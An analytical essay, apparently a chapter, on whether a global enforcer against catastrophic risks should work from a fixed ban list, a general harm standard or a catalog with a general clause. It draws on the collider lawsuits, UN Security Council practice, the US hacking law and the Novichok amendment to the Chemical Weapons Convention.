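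Other writers think some probabilities cannot be estimated. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that giving figures for events like nuclear annihilation misleads everyone involved. Phillips-Robins replies that officials have to decide anyway, and that any decision implies some view of the odds. New Yorkers may decline to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but those who ride it to work treat that chance as negligible. He therefore wants agencies to calculate costs and benefits even for extreme risks, and also to explain their reasons in words, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss gives a figure too unreliable to use alone.

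This is sensible advice for an agency comparing policies, which needs only a defensible decision. It helps the laboratory director less, because she has to predict the agency's decision before she hires staff.

### Precaution without a probability

Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against serious threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the broad version because precautions carry risks of their own, so a principle that forbids all serious risks also forbids most precautions. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he defended a version limited to catastrophes. He argued that people often underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophe matters, and that politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

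Under Sunstein's principle, when the probabilities are known, officials should mostly count unlikely catastrophes at their full expected harm, perhaps with some extra protection, much as people buy insurance. When the probabilities are unknown, officials should give special attention to the worst case under each option and consider choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, an approach economists call maximin. Sunstein adds that officials must consider the cost of the precautions.

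An enforcer who applies the sample standard using maximin doesn't need to estimate the odds of each outcome, but does need a list of possible worst cases. People can invent these without limit, so an enforcer who wants to exclude the absurd ones still has to judge, at least roughly, which are likely enough to consider.

Precautions can have terrible worst cases too. If the director's experiment goes ahead, a virus might escape and kill 20 million people. If the enforcer stops it, a natural pandemic might kill 20 million people whom the treatment would have saved. Maximin doesn't favor either option, and judging which outcome is more likely means giving up the assumption that the odds are unknown. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks partly because it is indeterminate in this way.

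A general harm standard works better where stopping sacrifices little. If an experiment has little practical value and someone has a credible account of how it could kill everyone, its opponents can accept losing the experiment much more easily than losing a vaccine. Particle physics has produced cases of almost this kind, though physicists would dispute that stopping those experiments sacrifices little.

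### The lawsuits against the collider

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) under the border between France and Switzerland to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. In 2008, shortly before the collider started, a few people sued to stop it because they feared it would create a microscopic black hole that might grow until it swallowed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the American law professor Eric Johnson, is the fullest account of the legal side.

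The dispute had begun with a smaller machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island. In 1999, *Scientific American* published a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether it might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek answered that this was not credible, but he raised the speculative possibility that the machine might make "strangelets", particles of a hypothetical kind of matter that could, in the worst case, convert the whole planet into more of itself. He thought this was implausible too, but the press took up the story.

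Two groups of physicists then reviewed the risk and found the collider safe. Their main evidence was that natural particles called cosmic rays have struck the Moon at enormous speeds for billions of years without destroying it. One group, from CERN, concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. A Cambridge physicist later showed that serious mathematical errors had led both groups to understate the risk. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero complained that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively.

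The arguments about black holes also changed. In 1999 physicists reasoned that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make one. By 2001 some theorists had shown that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. CERN's reviewers then relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that tiny black holes evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned part of the theory in 2004. In 2008 Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano argued that any kind of black hole that didn't evaporate would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

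The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied that a small risk remained, and suggested raising the machine's power gradually. Giddings and Mangano answered one of his two arguments within weeks, but CERN had not answered the other as of late 2009.

Four sets of plaintiffs went to court:

- In Switzerland, the plaintiffs sued CERN directly. The court dismissed the case because a treaty protects CERN from lawsuits there.
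- In Germany, a plaintiff asked the courts to make the government use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation. She lost and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court.
- At the European Court of Human Rights, the applicants sought an emergency order. The court refused in a short email without giving reasons.
- In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped to pay for the collider. They wanted it to carry out an environmental impact study first.

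The Hawaii case received the most attention. According to Tan, an editor at a law review, the government argued that Sancho had no "credible injury" personal to him, since the collider would have to destroy the whole world to harm him. Judge Helen Gillmor treated the plaintiffs respectfully and wrote that the debate concerned more people than physicists. But she dismissed the case in 2008 because American involvement in the project was too slight for the environmental law to apply, and she suggested that the question belonged to politics. A win for the plaintiffs would only have delayed the project while officials wrote the environmental study.

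An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It reasoned that because the United States did not control CERN, the lack of an American report would not cause the destruction of the Earth. Germany's constitutional court also rejected the case before it that year. It held that however large the alleged harm, the plaintiff still had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster. This was the closest any of the courts came to the merits. In terms of the sample standard, the German court put the burden of proof on the person who feared the catastrophe, though it set the burden fairly low.

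### Judging science that judges cannot follow

No court ruled on whether the collider was safe, so Johnson asked how an American judge would have handled the question. He first had to show that a judge could stop something merely because it was dangerous. Courts rarely do this, because nobody has been hurt yet and the injury may never happen.

In a 1946 case, a coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that supported the ground near a railway. The trial judge refused to intervene because a landslide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train, which was unlikely. The appeals court disagreed and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Courts don't apply this literally, since they would then have to ban trains too, so the sentence gives an enforcer little guidance about which odds are too high.

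A judge can grant a temporary order if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendant would from the order. The second condition is easy to satisfy when the plaintiff fears the end of the world and the defendant fears a delay. The decision therefore depends on whether the questions are serious, and the judge may have to decide that as soon as ten days after CERN receives notice. Johnson, who had far longer to study the physics, said that he could follow much of the argument but could not judge who was right.

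American judges normally screen expert evidence with criteria from a 1993 Supreme Court case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They ask whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it. Here the only decisive test was to run the machine, which would destroy the Earth if the feared danger was real. General acceptance strongly favoured CERN, but the field consisted of people who wanted the machine to run. Johnson thought that this made their agreement nearly worthless as evidence. He probably went too far, because a disaster would have killed the physicists too, so they had a strong reason to notice a real danger.

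The Hand formula did no better. Richard Posner had applied it to the Long Island collider in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years, and valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. He put the benefits of the research at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion. Once he subtracted the expected loss of $500 million, the collider had a net loss of $100 million. Posner admitted that he had plucked the yearly value of the research "out of the air", and considered it generous.

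Johnson reran the calculation with $350 million a year in benefits instead of $250 million, and $35,000 per life instead of Posner's $50,000, and the project showed a net gain of $1.1 billion. He also thought that $50,000 was far too low. Posner had chosen it because people demand little money to accept very small risks, whereas studies of dangerous jobs suggest about $5 million per life. Johnson objected that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was beforehand. At $5 million a life, extinction costs $30 quadrillion before counting any future generations, and the same odds produce an expected loss of $30 billion. Reasonable people who agree about the physics could therefore calculate either a large gain or a large loss from the collider.

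Johnson's alternative is for judges to examine the scientists' work in ways that lawyers can understand. They would ask four things:

- Is the underlying theory new or changing quickly?
- How likely are errors in the data and calculations?
- Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have affected the conclusions?
- Do the people giving the assurances have money or careers at stake?

Johnson notes that investigators of the Columbia space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the shuttle. In his preliminary assessment, CERN did badly. He stayed neutral on whether a judge should have stopped the collider, and wanted a court to hear witnesses and examine internal documents first. In *The Black Hole Case*, a proposal for a book on the same subject, Johnson (2022) still called the disaster scenarios scientifically plausible.

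His questions are a practical way to estimate the chance of a fatal mistake in the safety argument, which was the larger part of the risk in the example from *Probing the Improbable*. They don't measure the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. The safety argument changed twice in nine years, which is a reason for doubt, but each new argument reached the same conclusion, and the Moon survived cosmic-ray strikes throughout. The collider has also run for years without a sign of a black hole, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because in some of the scenarios the hole would grow unnoticed for a long time.

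Almost any ambitious project would do badly on the same questions. Researchers at the frontier work with new theories, believe in what they are doing and depend on it for their careers. The Columbia investigators knew that the shuttle had broken up, so they could look for the habits that led to it. A judge in 2008 would have found many of the same habits in laboratories that never had an accident. Johnson's method is more useful for deciding what to require before an experiment starts. A judge or enforcer who doesn't understand the physics can still ask whether anyone outside the project has checked the calculations, and can order a delay until someone has.

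## How much discretion each form gives the enforcer

Discretion is the room a law leaves the enforcer to decide what is forbidden. The sample standard leaves more of it than the sample list. An enforcer applying the standard to a physics experiment has to decide what odds are too high, whose evidence to believe and who must prove the case. With the list, anyone can check whether a virus is in Annex A.

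### Error, growth and abuse

An enforcer with discretion can make honest mistakes, and the record of medicines regulation suggests that these tend towards too much caution. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that the public blames the US Food and Drug Administration when a drug it approved turns out to be harmful, but nobody can count the patients who died waiting for a drug it delayed. Its officials therefore have reason to be too cautious, and an enforcer whose wrong approval could kill a million people would have far more. Once it stopped a project, nobody would find out whether the project had been safe.

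An enforcer's mandate can also grow through steps that each look reasonable. The enforcer might start with laboratories that engineer viruses, then move on to the companies that sell them genetic material, and then to the journals that print their methods. Eventually it might act against people who campaign to abolish inspections, on the grounds that the world would be more dangerous without them.

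Abuse differs from both because the enforcer knowingly acts for some other purpose, such as crippling a rival. Outsiders would struggle to prove that purpose, because when experts' estimates of a risk differ by a factor of 10,000, an enforcer can nearly always find one that supports what it wants to do.

In ordinary government, when an enforcer makes a mistake or abuses its power, a court can usually quash the order or the legislature can rewrite the law. An enforcer as strong as Bostrom's singleton has no such body above it. Its errors last until it recognizes them itself, and if it is abusive, it can silence the people who would object. When a national regulator wrongly bans a type of research, scientists in other countries may continue the work and show that it was safe, but the same mistake by a world enforcer stops the research everywhere.

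### "Any threat to the peace"

Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, adopted in 1945, is the nearest thing to a general harm standard in world politics. It directs the UN Security Council to determine whether "any threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists and to choose a response, which can include sanctions or military force. Five of the Council's 15 members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are permanent, and each of the five can veto a decision.

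*Petulant and Contrary* (Paige, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the phrase "threat to the peace", explains that the UN Charter's drafters rejected attempts to define it because they expected any list of the causes of war to produce quarrels and delay. They also expected technology and politics to change in ways they couldn't foresee.

For four decades the Council used the phrase sparingly. Paige counts seven findings of a threat to the peace between 1946 and 1986, a period with an estimated 73 wars between states. Scholars generally think the Council then had military threats in mind. It has since applied the phrase much more widely:

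| When | What the Council treated as a threat to the peace |
|---|---|
| 1948 | War in Palestine |
| Early 1960s | Civil war in the Congo |
| 1991–92 | Civil wars in Yugoslavia and Somalia |
| 1992 | Libya's failure to hand over suspects in the bombing of an airliner |
| 1993 | The aftermath of a coup against Haiti's elected president |
| 2001 | International terrorism in general |
| 2014 | The Ebola epidemic in West Africa |

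The Council's leaders announced part of this change in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), where they said that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources of instability had become threats to peace and security. They left those problems to the UN's membership as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies", but set no limit on what the Council might later take up itself.

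In 1993 the Council set up a tribunal, the ICTY, to try people for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. One of the accused, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. The tribunal's appeals judges rejected this in 1995. They called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than a legal one, and reasoned that a civil war could qualify because the Council had often treated civil wars as threats to the peace and other states had accepted it. The judges thus used the Council's own past readings of its mandate as evidence of what the mandate meant. They said the Charter's purposes and principles still bound the Council, but also that the wider its discretion, the less a court could review.

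The Ebola decision shows how far this reasoning can go. In September 2014 the UN Security Council (2014) determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak threatened international peace because it might lead to civil unrest and a worse security climate. A bad enough harvest or banking crisis could do the same. The vote was unanimous. According to The Global Observatory, a record 134 countries sponsored the resolution, the first to call a health problem a threat to peace.

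Very little coercion followed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* points out that the Council sent no troops and only recommended measures, which brought more money and attention to the epidemic. ESIL's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* describes that resolution as only a recommendation too. The Council went much further after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it ordered every country to pass laws against financing terrorism. In 2004 it ordered them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. *From State Security to Human Security* (2021) describes a continuing scholarly dispute over whether the Council may expand its work in this way. Many people would welcome the 2004 order, which covers weapons that a ban list would name, but the Council had begun writing laws for the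 whole world when its mandate was to respond to dangerous situations.

### What the veto restrained

The veto explains much of the Council's early restraint, since the United States and the Soviet Union blocked each other's proposals. Some scholars whom Paige cites think the veto was meant to prevent action when the great powers disagree. They also warn that agreement among members in the 1990s, when they used the veto less, made abuse possible.

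But the veto only blocks decisions and doesn't narrow the phrase. The permanent members can use it to protect themselves and their friends, and it has stopped the Council from acting in wars that killed hundreds of thousands of people, such as Syria's. It also hasn't restrained powerful states from acting without the Council's authorization, as NATO members did in Kosovo in 1999 and the United States and Britain did in Iraq in 2003.

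A catastrophe enforcer could copy the veto by requiring several independent parties to approve each intervention, as Bostrom suggested for surveillance. Suppose there are five parties, and each would approve a justified intervention 90 percent of the time and an abusive one 20 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all five would approve a justified intervention only 59 percent of the time and an abusive one about three times in 10,000. If they come to share an interest, as the permanent members sometimes did in the 1990s, the protection against abuse could mostly disappear without any change to the text of the mandate.

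Discretion also lets an enforcer do nothing. The Security Council stresses that its findings set no precedent, so a finding in one crisis doesn't oblige it to act in a similar one. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, it reduced its peacekeeping force there. Đipalo, in *The Security Council's Non-Determination of a Threat to the Peace*, argues that Article 39 imposes a duty because it says the Council "shall" determine whether a threat exists. On her view, the Council broke international law by not declaring the situation in Iraq in 2014 a threat, but no court has the power to make it do so.

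Paige disputes the common view that the Council's findings are arbitrary. She analysed records of its debates, from Spain in 1946 to Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, and concluded that each permanent member consistently applies its own idea of a threat, which makes the Council more predictable. Her conclusion helps answer the complaint that vague mandates give no fair notice, but it does less to answer the fear of abuse, because a state can be consistent in shielding its allies.

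### A hacking law that reached everyone

A mandate can also grow without being reinterpreted, because circumstances change while the text stays the same. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the US Congress passed in 1986 with sophisticated hackers in mind. The Act made it a crime to access certain computers, mainly the government's, without authorisation, or to "exceed" the access one was given. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which in practice came to mean any device on the internet.

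The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a federal offence to exceed authorised access to a computer. Once computers became common, an employee who checked her own email at work in breach of her employer's conditions might have committed that offence. Companies used the act in disputes with former staff. Prosecutors could describe almost any misconduct involving a computer as a violation, and could choose whom to charge.

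Lower courts disagreed for years about how to read the act. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police officer who had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for private reasons. By six votes to three, the judges held that people exceed their authorised access only if they obtain information they aren't entitled to obtain at all. They noted that the government's reading would have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile. The ruling corrected that reading 25 years after the 1996 amendment, and prosecutors had to follow it.

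The sample standard could spread in the same way. Few people can engineer a virus now, but if a cheap desktop machine could one day do it, owning one might count as creating an unreasonable risk. The enforcer would then have authority over every household with such a machine, without any legislature having chosen that policy, though it might be the right one.

Dickinson argues more broadly that general law handles new technology better than special rules do. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, so courts can apply the old law. Lawmakers who regulate a new technology directly have to guess how it will develop, often with help from the companies they are regulating, and their procedures are so slow that a rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. He thinks standards work better in these conditions because judges can wait until the facts are known.

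That argument favours the sample standard, but his evidence about enforcement does not. He argues that politics and career interests affect whom officials pursue wherever they have broad discretion, and he warns against giving them new discretion over AI. His two positions are consistent because he trusts courts more than agencies. Many independent judges apply the general law, mostly after somebody has been hurt, and other judges can reverse them. An enforcer preventing catastrophes has to act before the harm, and if it is as powerful as Bostrom's, no judge can reverse it. The hacking law also supports only part of his case. It was a special law for a new technology, as he says, but prosecutors could misuse it because its key word was vague. A list of forbidden break-in methods would have become outdated, but it would never have covered dating profiles.

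### Binding officials by rules or by reasons

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, thought that rules protect people from officials. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that government should be bound by rules announced beforehand, so that everyone can foresee how it will use force. He complained that putting words like "fair" and "reasonable" in a law leaves the decision to the official. He later added that rules should be abstract and apply to an unknown number of people. The sample list easily passes his first test, but an entry might fail the second. If only two laboratories keep a certain organism, adding it to Annex A comes close to issuing an order against those two.

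The American judge Antonin Scalia made a related argument in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). He wrote that announcing a general rule constrained him as well as lower courts, because he could not indulge his political preferences if they favored the opposite result in the next case. A judge who decides each case "on balance" can weigh the factors differently next time.

In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Dworkin (1967) argued that legal principles still bind judges when no rule settles a case, and distinguished several meanings of discretion. A sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men has to use judgment, but he can get it wrong. A sergeant told to pick any five has discretion in the strong sense, because no standard governs his choice. On this view, an enforcer applying the words "unreasonable risk" is like the first sergeant. Christie (1968),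 in *The Model of Principles*, attacked both Dworkin's conclusion and the distinction between rules and principles behind it. *Dworkin as Quixote* objects that the scholars Dworkin criticised had seldom claimed that judges have discretion in the strong sense.

Dworkin also recognised a weaker sense of discretion, which an official has when nobody can overturn the decision. An enforcer with no superior always has this kind. If it closes a laboratory because it misjudged a risk, critics can show the mistake but can't reverse the closure.

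Principles can widen a mandate as well as limit it. In an 1889 New York case that Dworkin used as an example, a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills would have let him inherit, but the court refused on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. An enforcer could treat the sample list the same way and decide that Annex A covers an unlisted virus because the annex is meant to prevent pandemics.

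Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, thought that Hayek asked for something impossible. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that modern government can't work without discretion, and that it should remove unnecessary discretion and control the rest. He wanted officials to write rules as they gain experience, publish their reasons and follow their own precedents, and he wanted somebody else to check their decisions. This would suit the 1,000 experiments in the cost example, because early rulings would guide later ones.

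Some enforcers could act only once. A strike on a hidden weapons programme might reveal the methods that found it, and every later target would then evade them. Scalia's restraint disappears in that situation, because there is no later case in which the rule could bind the enforcer. Principles in Dworkin's sense come largely from past decisions, and the collider lawsuits left almost no precedent on what odds of extinction the law tolerates. Most of Davis's programme also depends on repeated decisions. Without them, it offers only a second opinion and published reasons before the enforcer acts, if there is time. The enforcer could also publish rulings on imaginary cases, so that people could compare the real decision with them.

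A fixed list best preserves the restraint Hayek wanted, because its text exists before the enforcer acts. The list can't enforce itself, but it gives the enforcer's own staff a definite basis for refusing an order. An officer ordered to seize a laboratory under item (2) of the sample list can check the order against the annex. An officer told only that the laboratory is an unreasonable risk has to trust whoever gave the order. But under a fixed list, an enforcer with only one chance to prevent a catastrophe isn't allowed to act against a danger the list omits.

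### The choices a list leaves open

Davis was especially worried about the power not to enforce a law, which exists however the law is written. If 1,000 laboratories might hold listed pathogens and the enforcer can inspect 25 a year, it chooses which ones to inspect. Dickinson quotes the American judge Robert Jackson, who warned that a prosecutor can "pick people he thinks he should get" and then look for an offence. An enforcer could stay within the list and still inspect only its critics. If it can act only once, it must also decide whether to act against a stolen virus or wait for something worse, and the list doesn't settle that choice.

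A list also gives the enforcer no guidance on how to search for violations. "No one may possess a pathogen named in Annex A" is precise, but to apply it everywhere the enforcer has to look into laboratories, homes and messages. It may find information that is more useful for blackmail than for preventing pandemics. Enforcing a list may therefore require more investigative power than applying a loose standard to only a few large, visible projects.

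If the enforcer writes the list, the discretion has only moved to an earlier stage. From 1999, for example, the Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of people connected with the Taliban and later al-Qaeda, and a committee of its members drew up the names. Banks could apply the list without any judgment, but for years nobody outside the committee could test whether a name belonged on it. When the committee added a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, in 2001, he had no hearing and couldn't see the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the measures that applied the list to him, and the committee removed his name in 2012.

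Separating a list's author from its enforcer helps limit discretion, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, make this point about the American constitution, whose list of federal powers depends on standards such as "necessary and proper". A list of bans may also contain vague entries. The advantage of a list is that its author settles general questions in public, usually before knowing who will break it, while an enforcer applying a standard settles them when judging a particular laboratory.

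### How much abuse would cancel the gain

Suppose the list leaves a 0.55 percent chance of catastrophe each year, as in the earlier example where half of the blocked risk moved to unlisted activities, and the standard leaves 0.20 percent because it covers those activities but the enforcer misses some. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe would be 42 percent under the list and 18 percent under the standard.

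The standard also gives the enforcer more room for abuse. Let a be the chance of serious abuse each year that the standard adds to whatever the list already allows, and let h be how bad that abuse would be compared with a catastrophe. The standard is better only if

a × h < 0.55% − 0.20% = 0.35%

| How bad abuse would be | Most extra abuse risk the standard can add each year |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad as a catastrophe | 3.5 points |
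| Half as bad | 0.7 points |
| As bad | 0.35 points |
| Twice as bad | 0.175 points |

If abuse were as bad as catastrophe (h = 1), the standard would be better only if it added less than 0.35 points a year to the risk of abuse. Some people would put h well below 1 because survivors of a tyranny can recover. Others would put it above 1 because a tyranny that nobody can overthrow might last for centuries.

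If the enforcer's character is fixed when it takes power, the standard adds the risk of a bad enforcer once, at the start, instead of every year. With h at 1, the break-even chance of a bad enforcer is about 3.5 percent if the arrangement lasts ten years and about 30 percent if it lasts a century, because a longer arrangement gives the yearly reduction in risk more time to make up for the initial risk.

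Nobody can yet measure how often a global enforcer would abuse its power. No institution has ever had the power to stop any dangerous project anywhere on Earth, and the nearest examples are too different to settle the question. The Security Council has no army of its own, and its members include rival states. National agencies answer to courts, newspapers and elections, which are also how the public learns of abuses. An enforcer free of those checks might abuse its power more often and leave less evidence.

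Waiting for the enforcer to build a track record would take too long. Observers would need about 850 years without an abuse of power to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 0.35 percent. Good behaviour in the early years would prove little, because an enforcer that meant to abuse its power would have reason to wait until nobody could resist it.

People also disagree about what counts as abuse of discretion. In 2013 a US government inspector found that the tax agency had used inappropriate criteria to choose which applications for tax exemption to scrutinise further, and conservative groups said that it had targeted them. Later reporting showed that the agency had also scrutinised groups on the left, and one legal scholar who reviewed the evidence concluded that it had followed appropriate procedures. If investigators with access to the files and witnesses can't agree on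 whether one agency abused its discretion, nobody can measure the rate of abuse to within a fraction of a percentage point.

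## Amending the list or adding a general clause

Lawmakers can add an entry to a ban list when they discover a gap, or prepare for gaps by ending the list with a general clause, such as "and similar acts", that extends it to unnamed cases. Amendment keeps the list exact but takes time, while a general clause works at once but requires the enforcer to decide what counts as similar. In arms control, most experience with both methods comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members that opened for signature in 1993.

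### How long one amendment took

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons, and the other two cover chemicals that industry also uses. States must declare most sites that handle listed chemicals and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The schedules stayed the same from 1997, when the treaty came into force, until 2020.

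The Chemical Weapons Convention's list omitted the Novichok nerve agents from the start. Soviet chemists began developing them in the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but kept quiet during the treaty talks because they feared exposing their sources and advertising a new weapon. A former Soviet chemist described the agents in a book around 2008. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into them in 2011 and found nothing they could verify, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022).

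On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. That June, a man and a woman in a nearby town found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. The woman, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later.

| Step | What happened | Days |
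|---|---|---|
| Detection and proposal | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed new entries on 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| First recommendation | The OPCW's Executive Council backed them on 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Objection and vote | Russia objected on 9 April, and the members agreed on 27 November 2019 | 317 |
| Notification | The OPCW told its members formally on 10 December 2019 | 13 |
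| Entry into force | The entries took effect on 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The whole process took 826 days, or about two years and three months. The treaty fixes the last step at 180 days (OPCW, 2019). States need some of that time to work out what they must declare, and the OPCW issued guidance for them during that period (OPCW, 2020).

Reaching political agreement took the longest. A recommendation from the Executive Council becomes final if no member objects within 90 days, and Russia objected on the 85th. Russia had made its own five-part proposal, which the Council rejected because members could not agree on one part. Russia dropped that part in September 2019, and the annual conference of all members then adopted both proposals together. Without the objection, the three countries' entries would have taken effect about seven months sooner.

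The joint proposal was also broader than Russia's. It covered two whole families of chemicals, with roughly 300 billion theoretically possible members before counting some variants. Russia's proposal listed only seven members of the same families, and Russia complained that the joint one would include chemicals that were not very toxic. The broader listing had little downside in this case, because the scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of these chemicals.

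Even the broad entries omitted a closely related family of agents. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed this out in April 2020 and advised adding the family. In August, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on any schedule. According to the OPCW, the agent combined features of two of the new entries, which is consistent with its belonging to the omitted family.

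Measuring the delay from the Salisbury attack makes the amendment process look faster than it was. Governments had known about the Novichoks for more than 20 years, so the main delay came before anyone proposed an amendment. Secrecy caused that delay, and a faster vote would not have shortened it. It took an attack to expose the gap in the list. A treaty can still work this way when the first use of an unlisted weapon kills one person, but the first use of an unlisted pathogen might kill millions.

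### Faster amendment and the power to list

Lawmakers can speed up amendment by delegating it to a smaller body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An ordinary change to the treaty passes only if no state votes against it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. A technical change to the schedules is approved if the 41-member Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days.

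National officials can move much faster. In November 2021 the US health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 to its list of agents that laboratories need permission to hold. The entry took effect immediately, and the department took public comments afterward. No accident with such a hybrid prompted the decision.

In the earlier example, where people need ten years to find each gap in a list, closing gaps faster lowers the risk of catastrophe over a century. The risk is about 17 percent if closing a gap takes as long as the Novichok amendment did, and about 11 percent if it takes six months.

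That gain is about 0.06 percentage points a year. If abuse of power would be as bad as a catastrophe, quick listing is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of abuse by less than this amount. The corresponding limit for the sample standard was 0.35 points.

Quick listing adds some risk of abuse because it shifts discretion to whoever writes the entries, as happened with the Security Council's sanctions list. If the enforcer could add an organism to Annex A in the morning and raid the only laboratory that keeps it in the afternoon, an officer who checked his orders against the annex would find the organism listed, so the check would not expose the abuse.

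Several limits can preserve part of the list's value. Lawmakers can have a body other than the enforcer write the entries and require it to apply published criteria, as the OPCW's members do when they consider a chemical for Schedule 1. They can also make emergency entries lapse after a year unless the legislature confirms them, which limits the damage from a bad entry. A waiting period protects laboratories that had no warning, but it gives malicious buyers time to stock up, so an emergency entry might sensibly ban new purchases immediately and give existing owners a few weeks to hand over what they have.

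### Dogs, cats and "another pet"

Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, argue that lawmakers very rarely update lists because of the administrative expense and political difficulty. They prefer what they call a catalog, which lists specific cases and then adds a general provision for others of the same kind. They consider it a third type of legal command, alongside rules and standards.

Their main example, based on a Michigan law against cruelty, forbids leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. The named animals work like a rule, because a judge cannot acquit someone who left a cat in the car, however good the excuse. The words "another pet" give the judge some discretion, so rabbits, gerbils and hamsters may qualify. But someone who adopts an alligator and leaves it in the car has not broken the law, even though the alligator might suffer as much as a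 dog and protecting it would serve the law's purpose. The judge may consider only whether people keep the animal much as they keep dogs or cats.

Unlike a judge applying a standard, a judge applying a catalog compares the new case with the named ones and doesn't ask what would best advance the law's aim. Parchomovsky and Stein call this weak discretion, a term from Dworkin, whose example was a sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men. They also expect catalogs to improve with use, since each case a court adds becomes an example for later courts.

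Deciding whether a general clause covers an unlisted item can be nearly mechanical. The US Clean Air Act names almost 200 hazardous pollutants and also covers any substance that contains one of them as part of its structure, which a chemist can check in a laboratory. The American clause on "substantially similar" drugs is at the other extreme, and some prosecutors avoided using it.

A catalog works particularly well against substitution, because someone who can't use a listed pathogen will usually turn to a closely related one. In the earlier example, substitution left a risk of 0.55 percent a year. If a general clause catches four-fifths of those who switch, the risk falls to 0.19 percent. More than half of that remaining risk comes from activities that the list never covered and that may not resemble anything on it.

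### Where resemblance fails

A case that Parchomovsky and Stein approve of shows the difficulty with a general clause. A man in Washington, DC, had slammed his wife's head against a toilet. The law on dangerous weapons listed pistols, knives, blackjacks and other objects, then added "other dangerous or deadly weapon". The court held that a fixed toilet was not a weapon, because nothing on the list was stationary. It accepted that the fixed toilet could have injured the woman as seriously as a blow from a detached one.

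For an ordinary crime, that result is tolerable because other laws against violence still apply. But an enforcer with no wider mandate has no other law to use. If Annex A does not cover a new kind of catastrophe, as the list of weapons does not cover the toilet, the enforcer cannot act.

Judges also have to decide which feature of the named cases matters. American bankruptcy law does not let people escape debts that arise from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation", an old word for failing to account for money held in trust. The first three wrongs all harm the victim and involve bad intent, so a careless trustee would still owe the debt if harm is the feature that matters, but not if intent is. In 2013 the US Supreme Court chose intent. Parchomovsky and Stein defend the choice by pointing to the context and the law's punitive aim, which requires a little of the judgment about purpose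 that catalogs are meant to avoid.

Now suppose the sample list ended with "or do anything similar". Nuclear explosives, pathogens and toxic chemicals have several things in common, and the choice among them decides almost everything:

- If the shared feature is that they are weapons, the clause covers an unlisted nerve agent but misses a curious scientist who builds a dangerous organism.
- If it is that they are physical materials someone can possess, the clause covers that organism but misses software that disables the power grids of a continent.
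- If it is that they can kill a million people, the clause covers everything, and the list has become the sample standard with three examples attached.

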